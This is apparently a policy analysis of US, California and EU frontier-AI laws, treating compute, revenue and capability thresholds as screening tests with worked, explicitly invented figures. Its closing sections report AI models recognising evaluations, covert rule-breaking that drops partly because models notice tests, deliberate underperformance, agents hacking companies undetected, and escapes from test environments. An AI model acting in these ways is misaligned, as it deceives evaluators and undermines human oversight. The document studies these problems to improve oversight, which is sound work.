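In October 2026, *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act and too rigid, since only Congress could have strengthened its rules later. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, but wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies (quoted in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 24/7 Wall St., 2026).

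Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports. He said that 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 for leading models, so the rules would reach developers of much less capable systems. Well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms and independent developers, which would give the laboratories an advantage.

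His argument about costs is sound for any law that relies on compute alone. An examination that adds 1.4 per cent to the cost of a large run and 14 per cent to the cost of a small one favours large companies. Independent developers could also cross the threshold without a large budget if they fine-tuned an open model and the law counted the compute used to train the original model.

The argument is much weaker against Anthropic's June framework, which covers only companies that also meet the size condition. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, describing the leaked draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the final bill keeps the condition, a start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and earns $30 million a year would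 be exempt. Some start-ups would come under the law as they grew, which may be what Sacks meant by "eventually", but by then they would have $500 million in AI revenue or a research budget of more than $1 billion. If Congress dropped the condition, his objection would apply in full.

The hundredfold gap is also doubtful. Kumar and Manning's median forecast puts only two models above 10^27 operations by the end of 2026, so Sacks's figure applies at most to the very largest models. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were less than ten times above the threshold that Sacks called too low.

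## Tiers of scrutiny above the threshold

Sacks's complaint about a cutoff of 10^25 operations would be stronger if every flagged model needed expensive safeguards, because most of the money would go on harmless models. Heim and Koessler propose evaluating flagged models first, so that only those that show a dangerous ability need the safeguards. Statisticians call this testing in series, and the bowel screening programme does the same when it offers a colonoscopy only to people with a positive stool test.

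### Two tests in a row

Take the 1,000 invented models again, 10 of them dangerous. The compute threshold flags 30, of which 8 are dangerous. Suppose evaluators then test those 30 with an evaluation that has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. On average they find

8 × 0.90 = 7.2 dangerous models

and wrongly mark

22 × 0.05 = 1.1 harmless ones.

The table compares this with using the threshold alone and with evaluating every model.

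| | Threshold alone | Threshold, then evaluation | Evaluation of every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models evaluated | 0 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous models found | 8 | 7.2 | 9 |
| Harmless models wrongly marked | 22 | 1.1 | 49.5 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 87% | 15% |

As the last column shows, a bad result on the same evaluation is much less trustworthy when evaluators test every model, because only one in 100 is dangerous, compared with more than one in four above the cutoff. The filter also saves money. At the invented price of $2 million each, evaluating all 1,000 models would cost $1.94 billion more than evaluating the 30 above the cutoff, and would find 1.8 more dangerous models. That is worthwhile only if catching one is worth more than about $1.1 billion, before counting the cost of safeguards on 48 more harmless models.

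Two formulas give the combined result:

overall sensitivity = sensitivity of test 1 × sensitivity of test 2

overall specificity = 1 − (1 − specificity of test 1) × (1 − specificity of test 2).

Here the formulas give 0.80 × 0.90 = 72 per cent and about 99.9 per cent. Both assume that the two tests make independent errors, meaning that dangerous models above the cutoff are as easy to evaluate as dangerous models below it, and likewise for harmless models. This assumption is doubtful because a larger model may show a dangerous ability more plainly, but may also be better at detecting that it is being tested.

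Of the 2.8 dangerous models that the scheme misses, 2 fall below the compute threshold and 0.8 go undetected in the evaluation. A perfect evaluation would raise overall sensitivity only to 80 per cent, because later tiers examine only the models that the first tier flags.

Only a better or lower first filter can do that, but a second test reduces the burden of a lower cutoff. The middle cutoff from the earlier example flags 120 models, 9 of them dangerous. The same evaluation would find 8.1 of those 9 and wrongly mark about 5.6 harmless models. The two stages together would have a sensitivity of 81 per cent, and the evaluation would raise the positive predictive value from 7.5 to 59 per cent. The developers of the other 105 or so harmless models would pay only for an evaluation.

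### Capability thresholds in practice

The second test needs a capability threshold, the level of tested ability at which specific safeguards become required. Koessler and colleagues describe how a company or regulator could derive one. The company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, for example how large an increase in the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon. It then maps the steps from a model's abilities to that harm and looks for the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. Finally, it chooses safeguards that would bring the risk back down. Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates to inform the threshold but not to determine it, because the estimates are still too unreliable.

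In the EU, the second tier of scrutiny is in the code of practice, published in July 2025, that providers can follow to show compliance. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* lists the four kinds of risk it covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code asks signatories to define measurable tiers for each risk, mainly by what a model can do, with at least one tier above the level the model has reached. The provider then judges, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable and which safeguards it needs. This fits the screening argument well, except that each provider defines its own tiers, so two companies with the same test result can reach different conclusions.

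The companies' safety frameworks have a similar structure. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI needed sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new ways of causing such harm, and OpenAI also needed safeguards while developing it.

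In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed its policy's threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, but could not rule it out. It applied the stricter protections anyway, which meant better security against theft of the model's parameters and filters aimed at weapons questions. In effect, it treated a doubtful screening result as positive. Suppose such a rule raises the evaluation's sensitivity from 90 to 97 per cent and lowers its specificity from 95 to 75 per cent. Evaluators would then find about 7.8 of the 8 dangerous models and wrongly flag 5.5 harmless ones, which is a good exchange if the safeguards impose little burden.

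A company can also change a pass mark it sets for itself. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no law requires a developer's practices to deal adequately with the risks. ARI campaigns for federal standards, so it has an interest in this account. But the general problem is real, because a test isn't fixed if the company can change the threshold after seeing the result.

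#### California's two classes of developer

SB 53 also has tiers, but it sorts companies by revenue before anyone assesses capabilities. Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have to write a framework with capability thresholds, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The committee's analysis says the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls this a flexible approach that lets companies fill in the details as they work out what good practice is.

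The revenue threshold exempts some flagged models from the second test. If companies below it had trained two of the eight dangerous models above the compute cutoff, the law would require evaluations of only the other six. Evaluators would find 5.4 of those on average, and overall sensitivity would drop from 72 to 54 per cent. Some small developers would test their models voluntarily.

#### A federal order that starts with the second test

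According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 calls for classified benchmarking of a system's cyber capabilities to determine whether it is a "covered frontier model". The order has no compute stage. Its benchmarks are a more direct measure of danger than an operation count, at least for cyberattacks. But developers can't run them on a model they haven't trained yet, so they lose the early warning that a compute threshold gives.

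*AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* reports that the order's measures are voluntary and include working with the government to choose outside parties who preview covered models. The administration may be stricter in practice. In August, ARI (2026) wrote that it was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers face a second tier of scrutiny without knowing the criteria for passing it.

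### Independent verification

In most of these schemes the developer tests its own model. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns. California returned to the idea a year later with SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The bill text in *SB 813* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker GovBuddy, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The company being assessed may pay the verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the company can't control the verifier.

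Under the law's express terms, developers do not have to hire a verifier, and the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework. A verifier's audit is relevant but not decisive in a lawsuit over harm from the audited AI system, which gives companies some reason to pay for one. Even with the ban on payment by result, a verifier that wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid being known as the strictest.

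Nine days later Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which brought the deadline for the criteria forward from January 2028 to May 2027. He also asked for advice on requiring large frontier developers to have verifiers in their laboratories, and on having verifiers check the companies' frameworks and risk assessments. The resulting recommendations, which the Governor of California published in November, would make independent testing mandatory. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. The cap would be a top tier triggered by an activity, whatever the model's size. These measures all need new legislation.

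If verification becomes mandatory, its value will depend heavily on which results verifiers recheck. In the running example, the developers' evaluations mark 8.3 models as dangerous and clear 21.7, including 0.8 that are dangerous. Suppose a verifier's test is as accurate as the developers' and makes independent errors.

| | Dangerous models found | Harmless models marked | Overall sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
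|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 7.2 | 1.1 | 72% | 87% |
| Verifier retests marked models, and both must agree | 6.5 | 0.1 | 65% | 99% |
| Verifier retests cleared models | 7.9 | 2.1 | 79% | 79% |

Retesting models that fail spares companies unnecessary safeguards but clears some dangerous models by mistake. Retesting models that pass protects the public by raising sensitivity almost to the 80 per cent that the first filter allows. Verifiers who want to catch misses should therefore spend most of their time on models that passed. The gain disappears if they only repeat the developer's tests, because they would repeat its mistakes. SB 813 helps a little, since applicants must tell the state which benchmarks and methods they propose to use.

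### Requiring both criteria, or accepting either

SB 53 requires compute and revenue together for its heavier duties. A law can also accept either of two criteria, and the effects are opposite. For criteria A and B with independent errors, the formulas when a model has to meet both are

sensitivity = sensitivity of A × sensitivity of B

specificity = 1 − (1 − specificity of A) × (1 − specificity of B).

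When either is enough, they are

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − sensitivity of A) × (1 − sensitivity of B)

specificity = specificity of A × specificity of B.

A rule that requires both criteria is a form of testing in series. The order of the checks doesn't change the result, so it makes sense for a regulator to start with the one that costs less.

Suppose that a test of company size picks out 70 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

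| | Compute alone | Compute and size | Compute or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 8 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Harmless models flagged | 22 | 2.2 | 118.8 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 56% | 94% |
| Specificity | 97.8% | 99.8% | 88.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 72% | 7% |

Requiring both removes nine-tenths of the false positives but more than doubles the misses, from 2 to 4.4. Accepting either reduces the misses to 0.6 but flags more than five times as many harmless models.

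Company size and compute are not independent, because rich companies train most of the large models. In the example, size picks out seven of the ten dangerous models. If all seven are among the eight above the cutoff, requiring both tests gives a sensitivity of 70 per cent and accepting either gives 80. If only five are, the minimum possible, the figures are 50 and 100 per cent. Real companies are probably nearer the first case, so the formulas exaggerate both how much sensitivity California loses by adding a revenue test and how much it would gain by accepting either test.

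Under the EU AI Act, a model can face extra scrutiny because it exceeds the compute cutoff or because the Commission designates it, even below the cutoff. A provider whose model exceeds the cutoff can rebut the presumption of systemic risk. This works as a second test, but the provider has to start it. Heim and Koessler see a use for combining compute with capability evaluations, to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers, to catch the most widely used ones.

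Adding an alternative criterion to a compute threshold takes little effort only if the criterion is easy to check. Company spending is easy to check, and so are user numbers once a model is on the market. But if the alternative is a thorough evaluation, somebody has to evaluate the 970 models below the cutoff, which is the work the filter was meant to avoid. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would fit the purpose of these laws better than the 10^26 threshold does. But if a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one, a risk that the company-based approach tries to avoid.

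### Regulating companies instead of models

That last argument comes from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper. Dean Ball also wrote the Hyperdimensional essay against compute thresholds. He and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to large AI companies, whatever models those companies train. Their sample wording covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or plan to in the current one. They stress that the figure is only an illustration.

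Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law uses proxies all the time, but they think compute is an unstable one. In September 2024, about two weeks before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released an early version of o1 along with o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many leading models at mathematics and programming and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Training compute will also get harder to count. If a model keeps learning after its release, the law would have to specify whether all the compute used to run it is training compute. If a covered model discovers a better architecture, and the company uses it to train a new model with far fewer operations, the law would have to specify whether the new model is also covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions have too many possible answers, and that different states might choose different ones.

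They add that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal an important training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together as one system. It might also have a capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it, and the two could be dangerous together.

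The closest precedent is financial regulation. American regulators supervise banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. They approve medicines individually, because a pill doesn't usually change after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI development is more like banking. Their approach also removes the need to define a "new model". A covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, and again before any decision likely to greatly increase their abilities or risks.

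This would close much of the gap that McCandlish's disclosure revealed. Anthropic's models would be covered whether they took 3 × 10^25 operations or 3 × 10^26, as long as the company spent enough. A developer could also do little to escape coverage by training more efficiently. It could split its research among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, the split would be obvious.

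The paper is weaker on what happens outside those firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that highly dangerous abilities could spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they "do not have any very good answer" to the resulting risks. Even then, they would want rules for the largest developers, along with heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. The sample definition is also less precise than an operation count. It covers research aimed at models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a conglomerate could easily dispute which of its budgets that includes.

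#### The defenders' reply

Defenders of compute thresholds had argued against company-level triggers before the paper appeared. In April 2025, LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on the California experts' draft, argued that a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with the risk. It judged that compute, combined with other metrics, met those criteria better than developer-level thresholds. It granted that any threshold will go out of date, and concluded that definitions must be quick and easy to update.

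A company trigger identifies which developers to supervise but not which of their models to examine first, and a large developer may have dozens of versions in training or use. Ball and Ramakrishnan rely mostly on the company's regular reports for that choice. An evaluator with limited time would still want a quick way to rank the models, and compute is an obvious candidate.

A compute trigger misses an efficient model from a rich laboratory, while a spending trigger misses a large model from a small company. The federal FRONTIER Act adds a compute test to its revenue test to catch such companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves allow for triggers that require both tests or either one, and call a model-based trigger with company-wide duties a sensible intermediate step. For light duties such as reporting, requiring either one seems better, because false positives impose little burden. Heavy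 duties such as on-site verifiers are easier to justify if the trigger requires both.

Someone has to decide which companies count as frontier developers even in schemes without a statutory threshold. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, discusses a self-regulatory organisation for AI, which the executive branch is considering. This would be an industry body whose rules would have the force of law and bind all frontier developers.

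### The reliability of the second test

Every stage after the first filter depends on evaluations. The 90 per cent sensitivity in the example is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. The table varies only the sensitivity and keeps specificity at 95 per cent.

| Sensitivity of the evaluation | Dangerous models found, out of 8 | Overall sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
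| 90% | 7.2 | 72% | 87% |
| 70% | 5.6 | 56% | 84% |
| 50% | 4.0 | 40% | 78% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 16% | 59% |

When the evaluation's sensitivity falls from 90 to 50 per cent, the scheme misses six dangerous models instead of 2.8. The share of flagged models that are dangerous barely changes, and that share is what a regulator can check, so officials could be satisfied with the evaluation for years without noticing the additional misses.

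In 2024 Heim and Koessler gave reasons to expect evaluations to miss risks, in addition to the reasons that make results easy to dispute. Companies may choose which evaluations to run, and there was no mature group of outside testers. Heim and Koessler also warned that a set of test scores can look exhaustive and lead people to underestimate the need for a wider risk assessment.

Since then, models have become better at recognising tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked them to tell which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have ranked the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time. The human comparison group scored 92 per cent, but models have advanced a great deal since the study.

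There is evidence that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 not to break rules covertly. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it was being tested, and further experiments indicated that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests. The same doubt applies to Claude Fable 5.2's good score in Anthropic's misalignment audits.

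This evidence concerns how models behave more than what they can do. To spoil a capability test, a model has to underperform on purpose. Researchers have deliberately produced this behavior, but have observed it less often without prompting or special training. Test recognition is therefore a more immediate threat to evaluations for loss of control than to those for weapons knowledge. Evaluations for loss of control face another difficulty, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, because a tendency to deceive would probably arise during training, when a model's abilities and tendencies are hardest to determine.

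Events in 2026 suggest that checks do miss things. Newsom's September order refers to AI agents that worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". The order does not specify what tests those agents had passed, so it is weak evidence about pre-release evaluations in particular. In November, the governor's office cited dozens of escapes from test environments. These raise a different problem, that testing can itself cause harm. Unlike a colonoscopy, which occasionally injures the patient, a badly isolated test of a capable agent can injure people who never agreed to it.

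For now, the second tier consists mostly of developers' own tests. Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, say that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, and the state's criteria for verifiers are not due until May 2027. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) notes that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, but lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do and what can go wrong.

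Evaluators could estimate how often they miss dangerous abilities. A developer could train some models to hide a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability, then mix them with ordinary models and give them all to testers who do not know which is which. If the testers found 14 out of 20 models with the hidden ability, the estimated sensitivity would be 70 per cent, with a plausible range of about 46 to 88 per cent. The estimate would be rough, because an ability that a model was trained to hide may be easier or harder to find than one it hides on its own, but it would still be better than an assumed figure such as 90 per cent.
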